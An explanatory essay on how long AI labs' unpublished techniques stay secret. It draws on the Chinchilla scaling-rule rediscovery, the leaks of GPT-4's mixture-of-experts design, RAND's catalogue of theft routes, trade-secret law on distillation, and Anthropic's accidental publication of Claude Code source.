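# How Long AI Labs' Algorithmic Secrets Last: Rediscovery, Leaks and Theft

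## What an algorithmic secret is and how it gets out

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique, recipe or piece of know-how that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems better or cheaper. The main holders are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), leading companies have been publishing fewer papers about their improvements. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, attribute this to commercial interest.

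How long a lab keeps an algorithmic secret affects how quickly rivals catch up and how far ahead the lab could be without outsiders noticing. A common impression is that these secrets do not last. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, for example, says that news of improvements "seems to leak out quickly" and that researchers elsewhere have rebuilt breakthroughs from very little information. Testing this tentative claim requires agreement on what the secret is and what counts as losing it, and then cases with dates.

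### What counts as the secret

A lab builds a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in two stages. In pretraining, the first large run, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Post-training then shapes how the model uses what it learned, for example whether it follows instructions or works through a problem in steps. Both stages use compute, which means the specialised chips and also the amount of calculation they do. The result is a file of weights, the numbers the model has learned, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

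*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, calls algorithmic secrets "algorithmic insights" and defines them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes both the bare idea and its working implementation, but excludes chips, raw datasets, weights and general knowledge that is already public. A new way of cleaning web text at scale therefore counts, but the text itself does not. The two categories overlap somewhat, since someone who obtains a model's weights can sometimes work out part of the method behind them. Stolen weights can be used at once, whereas a method can be applied to one generation of models after another.

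The RAND team sorts methods by the stage at which they act. Training-time methods change the main run or the preparation for it. In mixed-precision training, the chips do part of the arithmetic with shorter, less exact numbers, which cuts traffic to memory and speeds up the run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known post-training method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the lab trains the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Inference methods act while the finished model is serving users. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next words and the large model only checks them. These examples are all public now, but they show the sort of thing a secret can be. The categories are fairly loose. Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another,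 appears under inference in RAND's main text and under training in its appendix.

Many such methods have the same effect as adding chips. This is usually expressed as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a lab with 10,000 chips finds a way to reach the same result with half the calculation, its effective compute equals that of a lab with 20,000 chips and the old method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is one and a half halvings a year, or a gain of about 2.8 times (2 to the power of 1.5), which they describe as "roughly threefold". Training compute was also growing about fivefold a year, so effective compute grew something like fifteenfold a year. The threefold figure describes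 the progress of methods in general, not the value of what labs keep to themselves.

### Why some secrets keep better than others

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties that matter here: size, access, medium, observability, transferability and shelf life.

The size of an algorithmic secret affects how easily it gets out. Some methods take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit into a few sentences. Stealing a large pipeline means moving files, which takes access and time and may leave a record on the company's systems, but a person can simply remember a short idea. Participants in RAND's workshop gave the example of the central mechanism of the transformer, the network design under most current language models, which lets a model weigh each part of a text against the other parts. An idea of that size could escape in an overheard phone call or a chat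 at a party. According to the workshop report, there is no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a lab cannot count on its best ideas being too large to leak this way.

Access is the number of people who need the method to do their jobs, and medium is where the method is kept, whether in code, documents, slides for management or people's heads. RAND illustrates both with an invented company. A researcher who works on training data asks a colleague on another team how a compute-saving recipe depends on the mix of data. The colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. A summary would have answered her question. Nobody means any harm, but the recipe is now in a chat log, on a laptop and in several people's memories, and it could leak or be stolen from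 each in a different way. Much of RAND's five-level security scheme is meant to prevent this spread by dividing knowledge into compartments.

Observability is how much outsiders can infer about a method from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in a model's answers, but anyone who used a reasoning model could see that it worked through a problem at length before answering. Transferability is how easily a method carries over to other models, chips and tasks, which affects how much a rival would want it.

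The most important property of a secret here is its shelf life, which under RAND's definition can end in two ways: a better method supersedes the secret, or another party finds the same thing. In the first case, the secret can become worthless without ever getting out. RAND says some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years, a range wide enough to be consistent with almost any policy.

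Using a training recipe also takes chips, data and engineers who can carry it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who learns the core of RLHF before its public description. That adversary would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it went on to train. An actor without the means to do so might still sell the recipe, or use part of it to close a particular gap. Engineers matter partly because of tacit know-how, which is skill that no document fully records, such as a feel for when a training run is going wrong. Anyone who has only the document will progress more slowly. Staff take this know-how with them when they leave, and the RAND report notes that former employees may not even recognise what they know as proprietary.

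These barriers protect some secrets much better than others. Only a few organisations can afford a frontier pretraining run, so only a few can exploit a better way of doing one. But many post-training and inference methods are cheap to apply, so the shortage of chips does little to protect them. A small team can use a borrowed technique to improve an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

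### The routes out

An algorithmic secret can stop being exclusive in three ways. A rival can rediscover the method independently, with or without a public hint that it exists. The secret can leak through talk, press reports, departing staff or accidental publication. Or someone can steal it, which here means taking it unlawfully, as alleged or proved in court.

Real cases mix rediscovery, leaks and theft. Suppose a newspaper reports that a lab has found a new way to train models, without saying how it works. The only thing leaked is that it can be done. A rival who then finds the method has rediscovered it with a hint, which may have helped a good deal because researchers then know which line of work to keep funding. Of the ways secrets get out, conversation between people worried RAND's experts most.

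Distillation is a disputed fourth route. A company puts a very large number of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* describes the copier as seeing no source code, weights or internal architecture, and inferring patterns from outputs alone. The copier therefore at first gains the ability that the secret produced, but may not learn the secret itself. This hardly matters to a customer choosing between two models, but it matters to the copier once it wants to build something better than the model it copied.

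### Where US law draws the line

Trade secrecy has become the default legal protection for algorithms, partly because copyright and patents protect them poorly, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Section 1839 of *Title 18* of the United States Code defines a trade secret under federal law. It can be a method, technique or process, "whether tangible or intangible", so an idea that nobody has written down can qualify. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

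The law forbids misappropriation, which depends on how the other party got the secret. The statute's "improper means" include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. They do not include "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". The US Supreme Court had similarly said in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp* (1974) that trade secret law offers no protection against independent invention, accidental disclosure or reverse engineering (working backwards from the product).

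Rediscovery is therefore lawful, however much it harms the original holder. Leaks can be lawful or unlawful. An engineer who describes a training method to a friend at another lab has probably broken a duty of secrecy. The other lab misappropriates the secret, even if it receives no files, if it uses the method while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from someone under such a duty. Even a party that learns a secret by accident can be liable for using it, if it realizes what it has before materially changing its position. Many of what people call leaks would count as misappropriation if anyone could prove the facts.

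Under the same title, a court may not issue an injunction that stops a person from taking a new job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". A researcher can therefore leave one lab for a competitor and take years of experience along. Courts then have to separate general skill from the former employer's secrets, and tacit know-how is hard to place in either category.

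Lawyers disagree, or at least differ in confidence, about whether distillation is trade secret theft. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers a successful claim very unlikely under current law, at least for distillation as the frontier labs describe it, though the practice often violates their terms of service. A trade secret lawyer writing in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* treats the question as open and knows of no published decision directly on point. The article's argument for liability is that the owner of a closed model has deliberately withheld the model and sold only controlled access to it, so mass extraction looks less like taking apart a product one has bought. Someone who has agreed not to build an imitation is also in a different position from someone who buys a machine in a shop. Against the contract point, LawAI argues that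 if every breach of a website's terms were theft, the concept would have no limit. That objection seems to me hard to ignore.

### Five dates

How long a secret lasted depends on which dates mark its start and end. Five dates cover most of what one would want to know about it.

- *Found inside the lab*: the lab's own researchers have the method and know that it works.
- *First outside report that it exists*: a press story, a rumour in print or a remark by an employee tells outsiders that there is something to look for.
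- *First public product that shows it*: outsiders can use a model that depends on the method and can study its behaviour.
- *First independent reproduction*: another group gets the same effect through its own work.
- *Published recipe*: someone, whether the original lab or another group, describes the method in enough detail for a skilled team to repeat it.

In a made-up case, a lab finds a cheaper way to train models in January 2030, and the other events take place over the next year and a half.

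| Event | Date | Months after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Found inside the lab | January 2030 | 0 |
| First outside report | May 2030 | 4 |
| First public product | September 2030 | 8 |
| First independent reproduction | March 2031 | 14 |
| Published recipe | August 2031 | 19 |

Suppose a lab discovers a method in January, a journalist reports it in May, the lab launches a product that uses it in September, and a rival is first able to use it the following March. The secret can correctly be said to have lasted four months, until the public learned of the method, or fourteen, until the rival could use it. An outsider who doesn't know the January date and starts counting at the product launch gets six months. That figure is the easiest to obtain, because product launches are public and the dates of internal discoveries usually come out late, if at all, but it leaves out the eight months in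 which the lab had the method to itself before selling anything.

The natural measure of how long a lab has a method that its rivals lack is the time from discovery to the first independent reproduction. This can overstate how long the secret lasted, because a rival may reproduce the method and keep quiet about it, so the first visible reproduction may come well after the real one. Legal protection can last longer still. If two labs have the same method and neither has published it, the method may still not be "generally known", and each lab can go on treating it as a trade secret, possibly until someone publishes it.

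The events can also happen in a different order from the table. A second lab can find a method before any newspaper reports that the first lab has it, and a training trick with no visible effect may never have a product date. Theft needs a sixth date, because a person can hold a stolen recipe for a year without training anything.

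## The rule for how much data to train on, known in several labs before publication

In March 2022 DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, published a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and the amount of training text. According to one account, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the rule and had not published it. If that is right, the secret ended because a rival found the same rule and published it. Of the five dates, only the publication date is firm. But one can derive the rule in a few lines and roughly estimate what it was worth to a lab that had it early.

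### The 2020 scaling laws

A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights. Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Labs measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported experiments at OpenAI on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss falls along smooth curves as models, data and compute grow. Doubling the number of parameters cuts loss by about 5% when text is plentiful. They also found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text only as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a lab would therefore train a model about 5.4 times larger on about 1.9 times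 as much text.

Other labs also used most of their extra compute to make models larger. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) lists GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, Jurassic-1 at 178 billion, DeepMind's Gopher at 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG at 530 billion. The largest has about three times as many parameters as the smallest, but each was trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

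Hoffmann and colleagues think the 2020 law went wrong partly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Labs usually lower it gradually over a run. The OpenAI team used one schedule for all its models and took some losses from the middle of runs, when the learning rate was still high. A model has a higher loss at that point than it would if its schedule had been planned to end there, which distorted the comparison between short and long runs. The 2020 models were also small, many of them under 100 million parameters.

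The DeepMind team showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that this alone explains the old exponent. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap between the two teams' results to the OpenAI team's use of small models and its decision not to count embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers.

### Deriving the new rule

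The DeepMind researchers trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted an equation for the final loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited training data. The constants A, B, a and b come from the experiments.

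Compute links the two penalties. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change. The budget is therefore C = 6ND, and a lab that has fixed its budget and chosen N has no choice left about D, which must be C/(6N). Putting this into the equation leaves a loss that depends only on N. Setting its derivative to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

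a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

At the best split, then, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens. Solving for the two quantities gives:

N = G·(C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(a/(a+b))

where G = (a·A/(b·B))^(1/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, both quantities grow as the square root of the budget, so ten times the compute buys a model 3.2 times larger trained on 3.2 times as much text.

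Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data. They also estimated the exponents in two other ways, without assuming an equation. In one, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss, which gave 0.49 and 0.51. In the other, they picked the best model for each budget from a set of training curves, which gave 0.50 for both. When size and data grow at the same rate, the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, and the rule is usually remembered as that ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter.

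### Spending GPT-3's budget

OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which by the formula C = 6ND took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that at 10^21 FLOP the best model size is 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 rule and 2.86 billion under theirs. GPT-3 used 315 times as much compute, which makes the best size about 67 times as large under the 2020 rule (315^0.73) and about 18 times as large under the newer one (315^0.5). The number of training tokens for each size follows from the same formula.

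| Same compute, split by | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule | 312 billion | 168 billion | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 2022 rule | 51 billion | 1.03 trillion | 20 |

OpenAI did not follow its own rule exactly. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that, because of hardware limits, researchers usually train smaller models for longer than is optimal. Even so, GPT-3 was more than three times the size that the 2022 rule recommends.

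### The test against Gopher

DeepMind's analysis estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but did better on nearly every test.

| Test | Gopher (280 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
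|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four. GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla does not fully isolate the rule, because DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), the mix of training text and a few smaller things. Its own tests on small models showed that the new optimiser helps by itself. Chinchilla was also more likely to have seen some test passages, since it trained on four times as much text, so the researchers put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on tests of plain text prediction. A smaller experiment, at 10^21 FLOP, isolates the rule better.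 The team trained one model of about the size that the 2020 law recommends and one of about the size that its own analysis recommends, with the same learning rate and batch size. The second, smaller model ended with the lower loss. At full scale, DeepMind had only Gopher and Chinchilla to compare.

### What the published recipe left out

Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce the fitted equation. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), they rebuilt 240 of the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour.

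DeepMind's fitted equation implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla at 20. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit to the recovered points gave about 20, in line with the two estimates that did not rely on the equation. They found two causes of the discrepancy. The published exponent for data was 0.28, while a comment left in the paper's source file gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13%. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best values, because the team had averaged the errors instead of summing them. The DeepMind team confirmed this. The same mistake made the results look far too certain. Error ranges as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

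So for two years the public had a sound rule of thumb and a faulty equation. A lab could copy the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter without loss, but one that trusted the equation would have built a model of 40 billion parameters with Gopher's budget. Other researchers had already used the equation's published constants to study how to divide compute between training a model and running it. The DeepMind team could have checked the equation against its original results at any time, but outsiders had to reconstruct those results from a figure.

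The rule itself has held up. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 team and the Chinese lab DeepSeek also found that model size and training data should grow roughly together, though DeepSeek found that better data lowers the best ratio of data to size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the practical guidance. For training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, however, the corrected fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A lab that has privately run larger experiments could still know a good deal beyond the published rule.

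The corrected equation also gives a rough estimate of how much compute the rule would have saved. The two penalty terms add up to 0.191 with GPT-3's actual split and 0.175 with the 51-billion-parameter split, so a lab that knew the rule could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of its compute. That is a gain of roughly 1.6 times in effective compute, or about six months of progress at the pace the RAND team reported. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the small models used to fit the equation, and it ignores the compute saved by running a model less than a third as large. That saving now matters enough that labs deliberately train some small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

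### Who knew first

The claim that rivals already had the rule comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), he estimated that insiders are about 2.5 months ahead of a well-connected outsider like him. He listed the Chinchilla rule among the few past secrets that mattered for safety, and said people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew it before DeepMind published it. He made this claim in one sentence, without names, dates or documents. In his conclusion he counted the rule among secrets that "one company had", which contradicts his claim that two companies had it, though he may only have meant that it was not public.

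Shlegeris talks to lab researchers all the time, and some occasionally tell him things that "seem like leaks of important proprietary information". He may well have heard about the rule this way, but he does not say so. I would treat his claim as credible hearsay.

Model sizes could in principle show whether a lab knew the rule before publication, since a lab that knew it would have had little reason to build huge models on little text. But Hoffmann and colleagues' list includes only one OpenAI model, GPT-3 from 2020, and none from Anthropic. A week after DeepMind's paper came out, the blog post *Is the scaling race finally on* observed that in the past year nobody had gone far beyond GPT-3's parameter count and published the results, and that this now "makes a lot more sense". However, Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, and cost alone could have kept other labs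 from going further, so this pattern doesn't show that they knew the rule. DeepMind itself had trained Gopher on about one token per parameter, so it had probably not known the rule for long before publishing it.

The better support for the claim is that finding the rule took little compute. The largest of DeepMind's nine fixed budgets was about a two-hundredth of Gopher's compute, and any lab about to pay for a frontier run had a strong reason to try something similar. OpenAI and Anthropic also had people in common. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 work, later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, according to *Scaling Laws Paper*, a blog review of that work. If OpenAI had corrected its law before he left, staff could have carried the discovery to Anthropic. If the correction came later, Anthropic may have found the rule independently. Shlegeris's sentence is consistent with either.

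The publication dates imply that the secret lasted at most 26 months. OpenAI's researchers published the mistaken law in January 2020, presumably because they believed it, and DeepMind published the correction in March 2022. GPT-3 came out in May 2020 with fewer than two tokens per parameter, which suggests that OpenAI did not yet have the rule when it planned that run. The secret therefore probably lasted less than two years, and it may have lasted only a few weeks.

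## How GPT-4's undisclosed design reached outsiders

OpenAI has never published the design of GPT-4. The technical report released with the model left out its architecture, meaning the network's layout and the size of its parts. What outsiders know about the design comes from people who talked about it. Buck Shlegeris estimates that GPT-4's pretraining ended around August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023. OpenAI must have settled the design before pretraining began, so the secret is older than that.

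### What a mixture of experts is

According to the accounts that got out, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model. A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts: attention, which is the transformer's central mechanism, followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. GPT-3 was a dense model, meaning every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward part of a layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that chooses which experts process each token.

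For one token in one layer, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The token arrives as a list of numbers. The router multiplies the list by a small table of its own parameters, which gives one score per expert.
2. The router keeps the highest scores, often two, and drops the rest.
3. It turns those scores into weights that add up to one. With scores of 2 and 1, the weights are e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and 0.27.
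4. The two chosen experts process the token, and the others do nothing.
5. The layer adds the two results in those proportions and passes the sum on.

The next layer has its own router and experts, so the same token may take a different path there. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Routers and experts learn together, which causes a known problem. If a router sends slightly more tokens to one expert, that expert learns faster, and the router then sends it even more. Developers have to push the router to spread the tokens out, and they learn how hard to push mostly by trial and error.

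Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral released in December 2023, is small enough to work through by hand. It has 32 layers with eight experts each, and a router picks two experts per layer for each token. The model represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers, and each expert consists of three tables of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or 176 million parameters. The experts in all 32 layers total 45.1 billion parameters. The attention parts and the tables that convert between tokens and numbers add 1.6 billion, which brings the model to 46.7 billion. (All the routers together have about one million.) Each token uses 11.3 billion expert parameters plus the other 1.6 billion, or 12.9 billion in total. Mixtral therefore needs enough memory for all 46.7 billion parameters but uses little more than a quarter of them to process each token.

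Patel and Wong (2023) explain in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that the saving matters most once a model is serving users. To write one token, a dense model has to bring every parameter from memory to the chip. At two bytes per parameter, a dense model with a trillion parameters would have to move 67 terabytes a second to write 33 tokens a second, the speed they assume the fastest readers need. They calculate that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not do this, and they put its limit at about 300 billion feed-forward parameters. A mixture of experts can be much larger in total, provided that few enough of its parameters are active.

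### Who said what, and when

The earliest claim about GPT-4's design appeared on 24 January 2023, seven weeks before the model's release. In *The AI Brick Wall*, Patel (2023) argued that dense models were approaching a cost limit, since one with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train. He offered paying subscribers the specific techniques that GPT-4 would use to get past that limit. In July he and Wong wrote that this article had revealed GPT-4's architecture "at a high-level". This is the newsletter's description of its own scoop, but if that description is right, paying subscribers could have known the outline before the public could use the model.

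Public claims with numbers followed in June. On 19 June Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI work on Microsoft's Bing search engine, hinted at the design, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*. The next day Latent Space released the episode that made the news, *Commoditizing the Petaflop* (2023), in which George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 had 220 billion parameters "in each head" and was "an eight-way mixture model". Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch software library who worked at Meta, supported his claim within hours. Hotz named no source at the time, and the hosts warned listeners that the GPT-4 discussion was "mostly rumor".

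On 10 July Patel and Wong published a much fuller account, again for subscribers, drawn from what they called "many sources". The Decoder (2023) reported the next day that the details had leaked on Twitter and Pastebin, a site for sharing text. According to these details, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of them active at a time. It was reportedly trained on about 13 trillion tokens, in a run that cost about $63 million.

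| Date | Event | Months after pretraining ended |
|---|---|---|
| About August 2022 | OpenAI finishes pretraining GPT-4 | 0 |
| 24 January 2023 | Patel offers subscribers an outline | 5 |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 without describing its architecture | 7 |
| 19–20 June 2023 | Parakhin hints, and Hotz gives numbers | 10 |
| 10–11 July 2023 | Patel and Wong publish detailed settings, which then leak | 11 |
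| December 2023 | Mistral releases Mixtral | 16 |

Hotz's version and the July version differ on the layout but give nearly the same total size. Hotz's eight models of 220 billion parameters make 1.76 trillion, and the July version's 16 experts of 111 billion make 1.78 trillion. Two active experts in the July version have 222 billion parameters between them, almost exactly Hotz's figure for a single model, and he also mentioned "16 inferences". He seems to have heard roughly the right numbers and attached some of them to the wrong things, as tends to happen when details pass by word of mouth. He also thought that OpenAI had trained the same model eight times, which is not how a modern mixture of experts works. The two accounts may go back to the same few people, so their agreement on size is weaker evidence than it seems.

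The July figures are at least consistent with one another. By the formula C = 6ND, training 222 billion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 55 times as much as GPT-3. A dense model of 1.8 trillion parameters would have needed eight times as much compute for the same text. The claimed figures give nearly 60 tokens per active parameter, well above the 20 of the Chinchilla rule. Patel and Wong recommend exceeding that ratio for any model that many people will use, to save on running costs.

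Outsiders could observe some of the evidence themselves. OpenAI sold GPT-4 at $0.06 per 1,000 tokens and delivered the answers at reading speed. Patel and Wong argue that a dense model with more than a trillion parameters could not have run at that price and speed on the older A100 chips that OpenAI used. But the price and speed alone were equally consistent with a smaller dense model, so the argument depends on the parameter count, which came from the sources.

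OpenAI had made no statement when The Decoder first covered the claims on 28 June 2023, and it does not seem to have confirmed them since. I think GPT-4 was very likely a mixture of experts, and that the exact settings are plausible but unproved.

### What was secret, and whether the leak mattered

The mixture-of-experts method was already public. The Decoder described the idea as nearly 30 years old. Google researchers had published a version for language models in 2017, and Google had already used it in a large language model called Switch Transformer. Rivals could learn from the leak that OpenAI had used the method for its largest training run, that it had worked, and roughly what settings OpenAI had chosen.

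The news that a mixture-of-experts design had worked was probably more useful than the specific settings. Patel and Wong list GPT-3, Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and two other well-known models as dense, and say they could easily name 50 companies training such models, so for most labs the news was a strong hint about where to spend. Knowing the settings saves some experiments, but a lab with different chips and data has to redo many of them anyway. The details The Decoder listed did not include the code or the method for balancing the experts, and its list of the training data was partly speculation.

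Patel and Wong thought that OpenAI was keeping the architecture closed because "what they've built is replicable", and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon. Hotz said, more rudely, that companies are secretive when what they are hiding is "not that cool". Both remarks overlook how useful secrecy is in this case, since a lab loses more by describing a design that others can then easily copy than by describing one that only its own engineers could build.

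The public record doesn't show whether the leak led to the open models that came after it. Mixtral appeared six months after Hotz's interview, which is enough time to train a model of its size, and DeepSeek began releasing mixture-of-experts models early in 2024, so the leak could have influenced both. But Mistral's engineers could also have found everything they needed in published research. Choosing two experts per token, which Mixtral and the reported GPT-4 have in common, was already a feature of published Google systems. Patel himself wrote in January 2023 that all the techniques he was about to describe had been presented by companies at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. A dated project plan from Mistral or DeepSeek would be better evidence than any comparison of release dates. I suspect the rumour made a known method seem less risky and brought some projects forward.

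Catching up did not require the leaked design either. In July 2024 Meta roughly matched GPT-4 with Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, using thousands of chips newer than OpenAI's, which no leak could have supplied. A comparable open mixture-of-experts model took longer. DeepSeek-V3, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as competitive with leading US models on several benchmarks, came out in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active. That was 28 months after GPT-4's pretraining ended and 18 months after the leaked numbers became public. Closed labs may have built one sooner, so 28 months is an upper limit on how long OpenAI had such a model to itself.

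### Talk as the main route

GPT-4's design seems to have got out through talk, the route that most worried the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted. The RAND team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in the room and ten separately, and the team also interviewed eight experts for about 45 minutes each. Two weeks before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on the ways someone might obtain an algorithmic secret. For each one they judged, yes or no, whether an attacker could feasibly use it and whether a lab could defend against it. They considered five classes of attacker, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 specialists and $1 billion. The team combined the answers into scores on a five-point scale, then compared the scores for attack and defence to find where protection was too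 weak or needlessly strong.

The resulting catalogue has 44 routes in nine groups, and 38 of the routes come from an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights. Five of the six new ones involve former staff, people coaxed into talking, or someone watching or listening to researchers at work. Participants consistently ranked the group of routes that involve people first. It includes bribery, extortion, employees who say too much at conferences, and former employees, whether they take files, as xAI has alleged in court, or only remember what they learned. The experts judged that even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick current ones into giving access, but that tampering with a lab's hardware suppliers would be much harder for weak attackers.

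The experts scored what they thought possible, not how often it happens. Most of the panel worked in security. It included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one AI researcher. Profession sometimes explained the participants' disagreements. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered shielded rooms and similar measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. A panel with more AI researchers might have ranked the routes differently, though the participants broadly agreed on the danger from insiders.

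Shlegeris writes that he occasionally receives such leaks unprompted, usually not from the researchers he knows through AI safety, who tend to tell him only what their employers would approve of. He says some labs are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and he often gets "great gossip" about one company from friends at another. Chintala's quick endorsement of Hotz is consistent with this. A Meta employee is unlikely to have vouched for a claim about OpenAI's model on the day it came out unless he had already heard something similar or trusted people who had.

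Yet Shlegeris also believes that relatively little information has been widely known across the frontier labs without being public. If gossip carried most secrets between labs, there should be a lot of such information. Possibly, secrets that become widely known across the labs soon reach the press too, as GPT-4's design did. Or most employees may have little to pass on, because labs keep some projects secret from the rest of the staff. Shlegeris mentions this secrecy, though he thinks a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outsider like him doesn't. His evidence is also biased, as he partly concedes with an "as far as we know", because he can list only secrets that somebody told him or that came out later, which leaves out the best-kept ones.

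### The publication of Claude Code's source

Companies can also reveal their secrets by accident. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly published about 500,000 lines of source code, in roughly 1,900 files, for Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported in Fortune that the company had confirmed the release of "some internal source code" and blamed "human error, not a security breach". Anthropic had apparently uploaded the original code, instead of only the finished version, to a public service for distributing software. It had exposed the source of an early version of Claude Code in a similar way in February 2025. Such mistakes are also common outside AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that more than 11% of reported US data breaches were unintentional disclosures by the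 breached organisations.

The files held the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, decides what it may do without asking, and manages what it remembers during a long task. They contained no model weights. RAND's definition of an algorithmic secret covers harnesses, and this one held a lot of accumulated know-how. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, counted 43 separate tools in a circulating copy of the source. The code also contained dozens of switches for features that appeared complete but that Anthropic had not yet launched, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

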